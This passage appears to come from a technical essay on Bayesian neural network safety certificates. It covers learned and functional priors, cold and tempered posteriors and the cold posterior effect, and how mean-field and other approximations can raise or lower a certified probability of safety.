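One can discuss these numbers, unlike a weight variance. With $A=1$, the probability that the output changes by more than 0.5 between two inputs 0.1 apart is about 3.3% if $\ell=0.6$ and about 0.002% if $\ell=1.2$. An engineer who knows the machine may be able to say which is more realistic.

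Tran and colleagues adjust the weight prior until functions drawn from the network resemble functions drawn from a chosen Gaussian process. They measure the difference with the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. In each round, they draw functions from both priors, evaluate them at a set of inputs, estimate the distance with a second neural network, and adjust the weight prior to reduce it. In the simplest version, they change only the prior variances of the weights and biases in each layer.

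This takes no training labels, but someone has to choose the kernel, and the computation needed to draw from the Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of inputs compared. Tran and colleagues report that the adjusted priors gave systematically better predictions than other priors. In a one-dimensional example with a gap in the data, standard priors gave overconfident predictions in the gap, while the adjusted ones kept reasonable uncertainty. They also say that preferring Gaussian processes is essentially a heuristic, since no theory makes them the right prior in general.

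The optimisation doesn't guarantee a close match, but a method in *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2024) does bound the error. Before each activation function, the method replaces the continuous distribution of values with a finite set of points, which can pass through the function exactly. The next layer's Gaussian weights turn these points into a mixture of Gaussians. The method bounds the error of each replacement and combines the bounds across layers. Gradient descent can reduce the final bound by adjusting the prior's parameters, so one can fit a prior to a Gaussian process and prove how close it is. The paper reports better posterior predictions than earlier methods for choosing priors.

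The proof covers the joint outputs at a finite set of inputs, whereas a safety certificate has to cover every input in a continuous set. The distance also translates only loosely into probabilities. If the version of the Wasserstein distance used in the proof is at most $\epsilon$, one can pair draws from the two distributions so that they differ by $s$ or more with probability at most $\epsilon^2/s^2$. With $\epsilon=0.2$ and $s=1$, that is 4%, more than the 2% of unsafe mass that a threshold of 0.98 allows. The proof also establishes only closeness to a chosen belief, so the safety of the trained network has to be proved separately.

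A modeller can also use domain knowledge to choose a prior. Tran and colleagues mention 2019 work by Yang and colleagues that builds constraints on the network's output into the prior. One such constraint could be that more braking never increases a car's speed. Constraints can add knowledge that the training data lack, but the approach becomes circular if the constraint is the safety requirement itself. By the odds calculation in the previous section, a prior that favours every safe network by an extra factor of ten raises a $P_{\text{safe}}$ of 0.83 to 0.98 without any new observations. Such a certificate could still be justified, but only by the evidence for the constraint.

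A prior can be learned from related datasets when these are available. Rochussen and Fortuin (2026), in *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, train a prior on datasets that share a common source. Small auxiliary networks convert each dataset into an approximate posterior, and are trained together with the prior. The learned priors produced sawtooth waves, step functions and recognisable handwritten digits, although the distributions over weights were still Gaussian and only their means, variances and correlations had changed. The problem with the standard prior may therefore be less its Gaussian shape than that it gives every weight a mean of zero and no correlation with the others.

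Rochussen and Fortuin also compared six inference methods under learned and standard priors, on three artificial tasks and a rainfall prediction task. The learned prior almost always improved the predictions, but large differences between the methods remained, so a good prior does not make up for poor inference. A learned prior can overfit when there are few datasets to learn it from. When predicting the age of abalone with only two training datasets, the best results came from learning 80% of the prior and leaving the rest at standard values.

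Rochussen and Fortuin, like Tran and colleagues, measured predictive performance, so neither result shows how these priors would affect a certified bound. Existing verifiers could compute such a bound from posterior samples under any of these priors, but the closed formula for the probability mass of a weight box would need changes wherever the approximate posterior has correlated weights. A more basic obstacle is that learning a prior requires several datasets from the same source as the task to be certified. Rochussen and Fortuin describe choosing a good prior from a single dataset as a problem that is still unsolved.

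## How cold posteriors change a certificate

Finding a better prior is hard, and many practitioners have instead changed the posterior directly by lowering its temperature. This often improves test accuracy, but it can also change the certified probability substantially without any new data.

### Two ways to apply a temperature

Cold and tempered posteriors, with $T$ below 1, differ only in whether the exponent $1/T$ also applies to the prior:

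$$p_{\text{cold}}(w\mid\mathcal D)\propto p(\mathcal D\mid w)^{1/T}\,p(w)^{1/T},\qquad p_{\text{temp}}(w\mid\mathcal D)\propto p(\mathcal D\mid w)^{1/T}\,p(w).$$

The likelihood is a product over data points, so raising it to the power $1/T$ has the same effect as a dataset in which every observation appears $1/T$ times. At $T=0.1$, one labelled image counts as ten. For a Gaussian prior with variance $v$, the exponent on the prior gives

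$$\left(e^{-\lVert w\rVert^2/2v}\right)^{1/T}=e^{-\lVert w\rVert^2/(2vT)},$$

which is a Gaussian with variance $vT$. Cooling to $T$ is therefore the same as counting every data point $1/T$ times and multiplying the prior variance by $T$. It follows, as Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, points out, that a cold posterior is also a tempered posterior with a narrower prior. For a fixed prior, however, the two can give very different certificates.

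Tempering is easy to overlook in variational inference. Many papers multiply the KL term of the training objective by a number $\lambda$ below 1, and Wenzel and colleagues show that this fits $q$ to the tempered posterior with $T=\lambda$. The published values they list range from 1/2 down to $10^{-5}$. In two of the sampling papers they list, a coding error set $T$ to one over the square root of the number of training examples. With 50,000 examples, this counts each one about 224 times. A certificate for an approximate posterior should therefore state the temperature, including any weight on the KL term.

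### From 0.867 to 0.9998 without new data

In the one-weight model, where the output is safe if the weight is at most 2.5, a prior variance of 10 gave a posterior mean of 1.951, a standard deviation of 0.494 and $P_{\text{safe}}=0.867$. Cooling to $T=0.1$ raises the data sums from 4 and 8 to 40 and 80 and lowers the prior variance from 10 to 1. The mean is still $80/41=1.951$, but the standard deviation falls to 0.156 and $P_{\text{safe}}$ rises to 0.9998.

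Ten times as much real data could instead have lowered $P_{\text{safe}}$, for example to 0.42 if the new observations had favored a weight of 2.6. Cooling repeats the old observations, so it can only strengthen the conclusion they already supported.

The same thing happens for any Gaussian posterior and one-sided limit. Let $z$ be the safety margin, meaning the distance from the posterior mean to the limit in posterior standard deviations, with a negative sign if the mean is unsafe. Cooling leaves the mean where it is and multiplies the standard deviation by $\sqrt T$, so

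$$P_{\text{safe}}(T)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{z}{\sqrt T}\right).$$

| Safety margin $z$ | $T=1$ | $T=0.1$ | $T=0.01$ | $T=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.11 | 0.867 | 0.9998 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.691 | 0.943 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.540 | 0.624 | 0.841 | 0.9992 |
| −0.1 | 0.460 | 0.376 | 0.159 | 0.0008 |
| −0.5 | 0.309 | 0.057 | nearly 0 | nearly 0 |

Cooling the posterior moves the certificate toward 1 if the mean is safe and toward 0 if it is not. A system whose mean is safe by only a tenth of a standard deviation at $T=1$ has a certificate barely above 0.5 at that temperature, but it would pass a threshold of 0.98 at any temperature below about 0.0024.

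Real networks have non-Gaussian posteriors, but the limit is similar. As $T$ approaches 0, a cold posterior concentrates on the most probable weights, which ordinary training with weight decay also searches for. $P_{\text{safe}}$ then depends only on whether the network with those weights is safe, so computing the certificate amounts to verifying one ordinary network.

For small changes in temperature, the covariance argument used earlier for the prior variance gives

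$$\frac{dP_{\text{safe}}}{d(1/T)}=\mathrm{Cov}\big(1_H(w),\ \log p(\mathcal D\mid w)+\log p(w)\big),$$

with the covariance taken over the posterior at the current temperature. Cooling raises $P_{\text{safe}}$ if safe networks have a higher log density on average than unsafe ones. In the one-weight model, the formula predicts a rise of 0.012 when $1/T$ goes from 1 to 1.1, and the exact figure is 0.011. Samplers can record the log density of each network as they go, so this check costs little, though for large networks it is as noisy as the one for prior variance.

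The choice between cooling and tempering matters most in directions the data do not constrain. In the earlier example of two altitude sensors that always agree in training, a single unconstrained weight determined the response to a disagreement, and $P_{\text{safe}}$ was 0.25 with a prior variance of 10. Tempering leaves $P_{\text{safe}}$ at 0.25 for every $T$, because the likelihood does not depend on that weight. Cooling to $T=0.01$ shrinks that weight's variance to 0.1 and raises $P_{\text{safe}}$ to 0.998, even though the training data contain no disagreements.

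Cooling also makes verification easier. With 1,000 independent Gaussian weights, a box needs a margin of about 4.3 standard deviations per weight to hold 98% of the mass. At $T=0.01$ this box is a tenth as wide as at $T=1$, so its output range is much more likely to fit inside the safe set. A certified lower bound can therefore rise both because the true $P_{\text{safe}}$ has risen and because the bound is tighter.

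### The cold posterior effect

Researchers cool posteriors because cooling often improves predictions. Wenzel and colleagues used the term "cold posterior effect" for the finding that test performance is best at some temperature below 1. They studied ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a text classifier that labelled IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. They sampled with stochastic gradient MCMC, which is related to HMC but takes less computation because it estimates each step from a small batch of examples and omits HMC's final accept-or-reject check. They averaged the predictions of 27 sampled networks for the images and 7 for the reviews.

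On CIFAR-10, accuracy and test loss both improved considerably below $T=0.1$. Even at $T=10^{-4}$, the averaged prediction beat both the ordinary posterior ($T=1$) and a single conventionally trained network. On the reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

If the prior and likelihood are right and inference is exact, $T=1$ should give the best predictions on average, so at least one of the three had to be wrong. Wenzel and colleagues examined inference first. On artificial data generated by networks drawn from the prior, their sampler agreed with HMC and $T=1$ was best. On the real data, the cold posterior effect persisted at every batch size, and $T=1$ still did worse when they extrapolated to infinitely many samples.

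They then varied the prior variance for ResNet-20, and the effect remained at every value they tried. In fully connected networks, it grew with depth and width. These results, along with what they had found by drawing functions from the prior, led them to suspect that the prior was a cause, though not necessarily the only one.

### Labels that everyone agreed on

Aitchison argues that the likelihood is mostly to blame, because the makers of standard image datasets left out ambiguous pictures. Suppose $S$ people label each image independently, and an image enters the dataset only if they all agree. If the network gives the label $y$ a probability of $p(y\mid x,w)$ for a single person, the probability of a unanimous $y$ is

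$$p(y\mid x,w)^S,$$

which is a tempered likelihood with $T=1/S$. For example, if each person has an 80% chance of answering "cat", four people all do so only 41% of the time. A network that explains the consensus well must therefore be more confident than 80%. The match with tempering is only approximate, because the correct calculation would also need the rejected images.

Around 50 volunteers classified each galaxy image in Galaxy Zoo 2. Aitchison compared a random selection of these galaxies with the ones the volunteers agreed on most. As the temperature fell, the test error changed by a factor of about three on the high-agreement galaxies but by only about 20% on the random selection. On CIFAR-10, lowering the temperature had a strong effect when training used one label for each of 10,000 images, but training on about 50 human labels per image nearly removed the effect. Adding random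 errors to the labels also removed it and eventually reversed it.

Other results fit the curation explanation less well. Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. People had screened both datasets, yet $T=1$ was close to optimal as long as training used only the original images. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022), which studies temperature through bounds on expected loss, also treats curation as only a partial explanation.

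Noci and colleagues then simulated the labellers with neural networks to control how many had to agree. The cold posterior effect appeared when they screened both the training and the test images, but not when they screened only the training images. Aitchison had found the same in a toy model, where the best temperature stayed around 1 when the test set included ambiguous cases. This weakens the argument for cooling the posterior in a safety-critical system, because a deployed system, such as a car that reads traffic signs, will encounter ambiguous inputs.

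### Altered copies of training images

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the images, such as mirrored or slightly shifted ones, with the original labels. Wenzel and colleagues used it for CIFAR-10. Izmailov and colleagues reran their code with and without it, and with two kinds of normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network:

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy, $T=1$ | Accuracy, $T=0.1$ | Test loss, $T=1$ | Test loss, $T=0.1$ |
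|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Filter response | yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch | no | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter response | no | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling helped when the data were augmented but hurt when they were not. On the film reviews, which were not augmented, Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC at six temperatures from 0.03 to 10, and $T=1$ gave the best accuracy and test loss. They concluded that the cold posterior effect was largely an artifact of augmentation. Their result for the reviews conflicts with that of Wenzel and colleagues, whose figures may have depended on the sampler's settings. With the default settings of the published code, Izmailov and colleagues got an accuracy of 85.5% at $T=1$, compared with the 81% originally reported.

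Data augmentation changes the likelihood because the usual procedure replaces each image with a randomly altered copy at every step, so the sampler effectively averages the log-likelihood over the copies. With $K$ copies, each copy's likelihood is raised to the power $1/K$, so each counts as $1/K$ of an observation. If a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on an image and 0.4 on its mirror image, the pair contributes $\sqrt{0.9\times0.4}=0.6$ to the likelihood. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues, 2022) argues that this softens the likelihood and makes the network underfit, and that cooling the posterior compensates.

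Setting $T=1/K$ would count every copy as a full observation. *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* (Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues, 2021) argues that this overcounts the data, because a person labelled only the original image and the copies inherit that label. The right temperature depends on how strongly the copies are correlated. *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) proves that tempering approximates the correct posterior under a model that includes these correlations, and matches it exactly in simplified settings.

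Nabarro and colleagues averaged the network's probabilities over the copies, which in the example gives $(0.9+0.4)/2=0.65$. Unlike the usual procedure, this defines a valid likelihood. They also tried averaging the raw outputs. With ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the cold posterior effect persisted in every variant except one, which performed by far the worst. An invalid likelihood therefore cannot fully explain the effect.

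They also question Izmailov and colleagues' conclusion. Augmentation encodes real knowledge, for example that a mirrored cat is still a cat, so a model without it is probably further from the truth. $T=1$ may therefore perform well in that model only by coincidence. The table gives this some support, since its best result by far combines augmentation with cooling.

### How much noise the labels contain

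In regression, the modeller can specify the measurement noise through the variance of the Gaussian likelihood. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the standard likelihood for classification has no such setting. A modeller who knows every label is correct has to use the same formula as one who suspects many are wrong.

To show the consequence, they treat the class probabilities at one training image as unknown and assume that every combination is equally plausible beforehand. With $C$ classes, seeing the label once at temperature $T$ gives the correct class an expected probability of

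$$\frac{1+1/T}{C+1/T}.$$

Under a uniform prior over the probabilities of 100 classes, the posterior mean probability of a training image's observed label is $2/101$, or about 2%, at $T=1$. Tempering to $T=0.01$ raises it to about 50%. A real network's prior is not uniform, so the figures will differ, but the example shows how cooling can express a belief that the labels are reliable. Kapoor and colleagues also built a likelihood with an explicit setting for label noise, which matched or exceeded the performance of cooling on image classification without changing the temperature.

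A prior might be able to encode the same belief, which is the subject of *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024). The algebra makes the idea plausible. A tempered posterior is proportional to

$$p(\mathcal D\mid w)\times\Big[p(\mathcal D\mid w)^{1/T-1}\,p(w)\Big].$$

The bracket acts as a prior, but it is not one because it contains the labels. We can remove the labels by replacing the probability of the observed label at each training image with the probability of the class the network favours. The bracket then gives more weight to confident networks, whichever class they favour. For networks that favour the correct class on every training image, the result is the same as tempering.

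For a certificate, an explicit likelihood or prior has an advantage over a temperature because it expresses an assumption that an engineer can dispute. For example, an engineer can check whether at least 99% of the labels in a dataset are correct. It is much harder to say what would have to be true for $T=0.01$ to be right.

### Small datasets and underfitting

Noci and colleagues also tested whether a bad prior could contribute to the cold posterior effect. A prior has more influence when there are fewer data, so a bad one should make the effect stronger in small datasets. They trained on random subsets of SVHN with between 4,096 and 32,768 images, without augmentation. The full dataset had shown no effect, but the subsets did, and the effect grew stronger as the subsets got smaller. Curation cannot explain this, since random subsets are as carefully curated as the full dataset.

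In a toy problem with two overlapping clusters of points, where a straight line is the best boundary, the cold posterior appeared to produce simpler boundaries than the ordinary one. The prior may therefore give too much weight to complicated functions. Noci and colleagues conclude that data curation, data augmentation and a poor prior can each produce the cold posterior effect alone, and that a single fix is unlikely.

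*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) shows that when the cold posterior effect occurs, the ordinary posterior underfits, since a slightly lower temperature reduces the loss on the training data as well as on the test data. Underfitting doesn't identify the cause, because an overly soft likelihood and an overly strong prior can both lead to it. But it does provide a simple check, because if the $T=1$ posterior already fits the training data as well as its colder versions do, there is no cold posterior effect to justify cooling.

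The dependence on dataset size complicates certificates because a single temperature applies to the whole input space, but the amount of data varies within it. In the collision-avoidance study by Wicker and colleagues, strong turns had the fewest safe boxes and possibly the fewest training examples. A temperature chosen for average performance would mostly reflect the common manoeuvres, but it would also raise or lower the certificates for the rare ones.

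### Seven inference methods, four priors

Most of this evidence comes from expensive samplers. Cheng and colleagues asked in 2026 whether it carries over to the cheaper methods that practitioners use. They compared seven:

- two versions of mean-field variational inference, the standard one by Blundell and colleagues and a newer one called IVON, which uses a different optimiser
- a Laplace approximation that also replaces the network with a linear function of its weights near the trained solution
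- four particle methods, which train a group of networks together, pulling each towards high posterior density while pushing them apart. Two of the methods push the weights apart, and the other two push the predictions apart.

They combined these with Gaussian priors and with the heavier-tailed Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors, though the Laplace approximation could use only the priors its software supported. The datasets were MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, without augmentation, and the temperature ranged from 1 down to $10^{-7}$. They cooled the full posterior, including the prior, and ran every combination with three random seeds.

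The prior family made little difference. For a given method and dataset, the accuracy curves for the four priors largely overlapped at every temperature. The uncertainty measures differed somewhat between priors, for example with one particle method on FashionMNIST, but much less than they differed between methods. In the sampling experiments of Fortuin and colleagues, by contrast, heavy-tailed priors improved dense networks and weakened the cold posterior effect. A crude approximation may lose the details in which the priors differ.

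The inference method mattered much more. Both mean-field methods improved markedly with cooling but still performed worst overall, even at their best temperatures. The Laplace approximation had good test loss, but its stated probabilities did not match how often it was right. Particle methods that pushed weights apart hardly responded to temperature, and those that pushed predictions apart responded slightly. Particle methods performed best overall, often matching or beating ordinary training. Cheng and colleagues therefore advise choosing the inference method first, then tuning the temperature, before spending effort on simple prior families.

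This advice concerns predictions, and the study computed no certificates. It also fixed the scale of each prior, so it compares shapes but not widths, and width greatly changed $P_{\text{safe}}$ in the one-weight model. Cheng and colleagues chose the learning rate and other training settings by validation accuracy, separately for each temperature. They acknowledge that this may favour accuracy over good uncertainty estimates, and they attribute odd spikes in the uncertainty measures for the Laplace approximation to this choice. They also warn against concluding that priors are unimportant, since structured or learned priors could behave differently.

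Two priors that yield the same accuracy can still yield different certificates. Accuracy depends on which class the averaged prediction favours, while $P_{\text{safe}}$ depends on how much posterior mass lies on networks that fail somewhere in the input set. Heavy tails could therefore change $P_{\text{safe}}$ without visibly affecting accuracy.

### Correction or unearned confidence

One can see a cooled certificate as a correction. If the likelihood is too soft or the approximation is poor, the certificate at $T=1$ also describes the wrong distribution, so there is no reason to trust it more than a cooled one. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that cooling can partly offset the errors of mean-field inference.

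Networks drawn from a colder posterior can also be more accurate. Izmailov and colleagues added heavy noise (standard deviation 3) to MNIST test images. A single HMC sample at $T=1$ classified around 20% of them correctly, compared with nearly 60% for an ordinary network. Changing the prior scale did not close the gap at $T=1$, but at $T=10^{-3}$ HMC performed about as well as ordinary training. If colder networks make fewer mistakes, a higher $P_{\text{safe}}$ would reflect a real improvement.

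The opposing view is that cooling creates confidence without evidence. Suppose the weight in the one-weight model represents an unknown property of a machine, and its true value of 2.6 makes the machine unsafe. With a prior variance of 10, a certificate at $T=1$ would wrongly exceed 0.98 in about 1.6% of datasets with the same inputs. This rate would rise to 23% at $T=0.1$ and approach 47% as $T$ approaches 0.

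Which view is right depends mainly on what the weights represent. If the operator installs one network drawn from the cooled posterior, and the correct output is known throughout the input set, the certificate is as valid as one computed at $T=1$. But if the weights describe an uncertain environment, cooling in effect counts the same data more than once, which cannot justify a stronger belief about that environment.

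Anyone making the correction argument also has to explain why the temperature should go down. Statisticians have long recommended temperatures above 1 for misspecified models, to keep the posterior from narrowing too fast. Noci and colleagues suggest that warming helps when the prior favours overly simple functions, and cooling helps when it favours overly complicated ones. An engineer therefore can't tell whether a certificate is too high or too low just from knowing that the model is wrong.

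### What a tuned temperature justifies

In practice, developers choose the temperature that gives the best results on held-out data. Those results are good evidence that the averaged prediction will do well on similar inputs, but much weaker evidence about the share of the posterior that is safe.

In the one-weight model, cooling does not move the posterior mean, so the averaged prediction is the same at every temperature and no measure of point accuracy could distinguish $T=1$ from $T=0.1$. Yet cooling from $T=1$ to $T=0.1$ reduces the posterior mass on unsafe weights by a factor of about 600. The log-likelihood of new observations does depend on the temperature, but only slightly, because most of the predictive variance comes from measurement noise rather than uncertainty about the weight. If the model at $T=1$ is correct, cooling to 0.1 lowers the expected log-likelihood of an observation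 at $x=1$ by about 0.01. A developer could easily miss this difference, or choose the lower temperature because of chance variation in the validation set.

The choice of score also matters. Nabarro and colleagues compare log-likelihood with expected calibration error, which averages the gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If a network assigns a probability of 0.001% to an event that happens 0.1% of the time, the calibration error is less than 0.1 percentage points, though the risk is a hundred times higher than stated. Log-likelihood penalises this mistake heavily, so it is the better guide for rare and dangerous events. But it measures only the averaged prediction, and only at inputs in the validation set.

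The best temperature can also differ between kinds of input. In the MNIST experiment by Izmailov and colleagues, HMC at $T=1$ and at $T=10^{-3}$ had very similar accuracy on clean images but not on noisy ones. A validation set of clean images would have given almost no reason to prefer either temperature, but a certificate for a set of noisy inputs could depend heavily on the choice.

A more relevant test would measure how often certificates are wrong. With a simulator, a developer could create many environments whose safety is known, generate a training set from each, and count how many unsafe ones pass at each temperature. This calculation gave the 1.6% and 23% above. Its result would apply to the real system only as far as the simulated environments resemble the real one. The developer would also have to fix the temperature before computing the certificate that goes to the regulator.

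## How variational and other approximations change a certificate

Unlike cooling, which is a deliberate change to the posterior, approximation is done out of necessity. A bound proved for the approximate posterior $q$ is enough for an operator who deploys networks drawn from $q$, or their average. But someone who treats a certified 98% as a degree of belief about the world is relying on the exact posterior, and needs to know how much its safe mass could differ from that of $q$.

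### From the approximate posterior to the exact one

Let $p$ stand for the exact posterior, and let $a=q(H)$ and $b=p(H)$ be the probabilities that $q$ and $p$ give to the set $H$ of safe weights. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between $q$ and $p$ splits into three parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathrm{kl}(a\,\|\,b)+a\,\mathrm{KL}(q_H\,\|\,p_H)+(1-a)\,\mathrm{KL}(q_U\,\|\,p_U).$$

Here $q_H$ and $p_H$ are the two distributions restricted to safe weights, and $q_U$ and $p_U$ are their restrictions to unsafe weights. The first part is the binary divergence, which depends only on $a$ and $b$:

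$$\mathrm{kl}(a\,\|\,b)=a\ln\frac ab+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

The other two parts cannot be negative, so

$$\mathrm{kl}(a\,\|\,b)\ \le\ \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

This is an instance of the data-processing inequality, which states that discarding information never makes two distributions easier to tell apart. Here we discard everything about a network except whether it is safe. If $q$ certifies 0.98, solving for the smallest $b$ gives the lowest safe mass the exact posterior could have. The divergence is in nats because the logarithms are natural.

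| Divergence of $q$ from $p$ (nats) | Lowest possible exact $P_{\text{safe}}$ |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.973 |
| 0.01 | 0.953 |
| 0.1 | 0.849 |
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.00003 |

These limits are the tightest possible without further information about $p$. If $q$ and $p$ differ only in how they divide probability between safe and unsafe weights, the last two terms of the sum are zero and the exact posterior reaches the limit.

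Ten nats is not much for a neural network. Suppose $q$ matches the exact posterior except that the standard deviation of every weight is 10% too small. Each weight then contributes about 0.0104 nats, so 1,000 independent weights contribute 10.4. An approximation that looks accurate for each weight can therefore leave the exact safe mass almost completely undetermined.

The divergence is also normally unknown. Variational inference minimises the objective from the first section, which is the divergence from the prior minus the expected log-likelihood. The divergence from the exact posterior is

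$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\ln p(\mathcal D)+\Big(\mathrm{KL}\big[q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big]-\mathbb E_q\big[\log p(\mathcal D\mid w)\big]\Big).$$

We can track the value in the large brackets during training, but we cannot compute $p(\mathcal D)$, the intractable integral that made the approximation necessary. If the objective falls by 3 nats, the divergence also falls by 3 nats, but we cannot tell whether it went from 103 to 100 or from 3 to 0.

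For classifiers, the divergence has a crude upper limit. Label probabilities are at most 1, so $\ln p(\mathcal D)\le0$, and the divergence is at most the final value of the training objective. That value is very large. With 50,000 training images and an average loss of 0.1 nats per image, the likelihood term alone is 5,000 nats.

### Relabelled neurons and missed peaks

Sometimes the divergence is large for a harmless reason. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. The collision-avoidance networks have 125 hidden neurons, so the exact posterior contains $125!$ equivalent copies of every region of weight space. An approximation that covers only one copy has a divergence of at least $\ln(125!)\approx482$ nats, even if it describes that copy perfectly and gives the correct $P_{\text{safe}}$.

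One way around this is to compare distributions over outputs instead of weights. The data-processing inequality implies that the divergence between outputs is never larger than the divergence between weights, and it can be far smaller. But the exact output distribution is as hard to compute as the exact posterior.

Missing a peak is more serious when its networks compute different functions from those in the other peaks. Suppose the exact posterior has two peaks of equal mass. In one, 98% of the networks are safe, and in the other, none are. If $q$ matches the safer peak perfectly, the certificate is 0.98 while the exact value is 0.49, even though the divergence is only $\ln 2\approx0.69$ nats.

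Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, give evidence that different peaks can contain different functions. They replaced the Gaussian prior on the inner weights of two-layer networks with 200,000 fixed candidates drawn from it. The exact distribution of predictions is then a weighted mixture of Gaussians, one for each candidate. For several network sizes, this mixture had more than one peak at a given test input. With ten inputs, up to 98% of the candidates contributed noticeably in some settings.

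A Laplace approximation would miss all but one of these peaks, and most variational fits would miss some. With a continuous prior, more candidates could fill the gaps and merge the peaks into one broad peak. Fisher and Marzouk point out that even then, an approximation based on one good candidate would understate the uncertainty.

The transfer bound gives no information about a finite set of HMC samples, because the divergence of such a set from a continuous distribution is infinite. We need a statistical argument instead. If 50 networks were independent draws from the exact posterior and all of them passed verification, we could conclude with 95% confidence that the exact $P_{\text{safe}}$ is at least 0.94. But consecutive HMC samples are correlated, and a chain may never reach some of the posterior's peaks, so the real assurance is weaker.

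### Harmonic means

The transfer bound allows for errors in either direction. To find out which way mean-field inference errs, we need a model whose exact posterior we can compute. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) uses Bayesian linear regression, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus Gaussian noise and the posterior is exactly Gaussian.

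In this model the best mean-field approximation has the correct mean, so only the variances can be wrong. Let $\Sigma$ be the exact covariance matrix, with principal directions $v_1,\dots,v_P$ and variances $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_P$ along them, where $P$ is the number of weights. The mean-field variance $d_j$ of weight $j$ satisfies

$$\frac1{d_j}=\big(\Sigma^{-1}\big)_{jj}=\sum_{k=1}^{P}\frac{c_{jk}}{\delta_k},$$

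where $c_{jk}$ is the squared $j$th component of $v_k$, and the $c_{jk}$ for each weight sum to 1. The mean-field variance is therefore a weighted harmonic mean of the exact variances. A harmonic mean stays close to its smallest terms. For example, the harmonic mean of 0.01 and 1 is about 0.02, while their ordinary average is 0.505.

Mean-field inference is usually described as overconfident because the exact variance of each weight is the weighted arithmetic mean of the same $\delta_k$, which is never below the harmonic mean. Its predictions are also too confident on average when the input is equally likely to point in any direction.

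But real test inputs usually resemble the training inputs, and for those the mean-field approximation overestimates the variance. If the prior variances are equal, the exact variance is smallest along the direction in which the training inputs vary most, because the data constrain that direction best. A weighted harmonic mean is never smaller than its smallest term, so the mean-field variance along this direction is at least as large as the exact variance. Odgers and colleagues also prove that, averaged over the training inputs, the mean-field variance of the prediction is never below the exact variance.

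If we divide the mean-field variance by the exact variance along each principal direction, the $P$ ratios always average 1. An approximation that is too narrow in some directions must therefore be too wide in others, and being slightly too narrow in a thousand directions can make it far too wide in one.

### One certificate for two different directions

Suppose every weight in a model has a prior variance of 1, and therefore a prior precision (the inverse of variance) of 1. All training inputs lie along the diagonal, where the input variables are equal, and the data add a precision of 99 in that direction. The exact posterior variance is $1/(1+99)=0.01$ along the diagonal and remains 1 in every perpendicular direction.

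The diagonal lies at the same angle to every weight, so the information is shared out equally among them, and each weight has the mean-field variance

$$d=\frac{1}{1+99/P}.$$

Suppose the input has length 1 and the output is safe if it exceeds its posterior mean by no more than 0.3. Then $P_{\text{safe}}$ is $\Phi(0.3/s)$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the output. The exact value is $\Phi(0.3/0.1)=0.999$ along the data direction and $\Phi(0.3)=0.62$ at right angles to it. The mean-field approximation gives the same value in both directions, because it gives every weight the same variance and no correlations.

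| Number of weights | Mean-field standard deviation | Mean-field $P_{\text{safe}}$, either direction | Exact, along the data | Exact, orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.141 | 0.98 | 0.999 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.303 | 0.84 | 0.999 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.709 | 0.66 | 0.999 | 0.62 |
| 1,024 | 0.955 | 0.62 | 0.999 | 0.62 |

With two weights, the mean-field certificate is slightly too low for inputs like the training data and much too high for inputs unlike them. The overestimate is the dangerous error because it occurs where data are missing. If the two weights belong to the altitude sensors from the earlier example, which agree throughout training, the mean-field certificate would be 0.98 when the sensors disagree, but the exact posterior gives 0.62.

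With 1,024 weights, the orthogonal certificate is almost exactly right, but the approximation has lost nearly everything the data revealed. A system that is safe with probability 0.999 on familiar inputs would fail certification by a wide margin, which is a serious but conservative error.

Too much variance moves a one-sided probability towards one half, from either side, so it is not conservative for every purpose. If the posterior mean were unsafe by 0.3, the exact $P_{\text{safe}}$ along the data direction would be 0.001, but the mean-field value with 1,024 weights would be 0.38. The mean-field value would still fail a threshold of 0.98, but a regulator looking for provably unsafe regions would miss this one.

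The size of the divergence does not predict which error occurs. It is 1.6 nats with two weights and 45 nats with 1,024, yet the dangerous error occurs with two. With two weights, the transfer bound allows an exact value as low as 0.18 for any safety requirement that $q$ certifies at 0.98, and the true value in the orthogonal direction is 0.62. With 1,024 weights, the bound is useless when computed over all the weights, but the divergence between the distributions of the orthogonal output alone is 0.002 nats, which guarantees an exact value of at least 0.59.

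Odgers and colleagues also prove that the mean-field variance returns to the prior variance as the number of weights grows, as if there had been no data. Their proof requires the total information along the diagonal to stay fixed. If each input variable keeps the same typical size while more are added, that total grows in proportion to their number, and the mean-field variance stays at a fixed fraction of the prior variance. It would still be too large by a growing factor, because the exact variance along the data direction would keep shrinking.

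### Why one temperature cannot correct both errors

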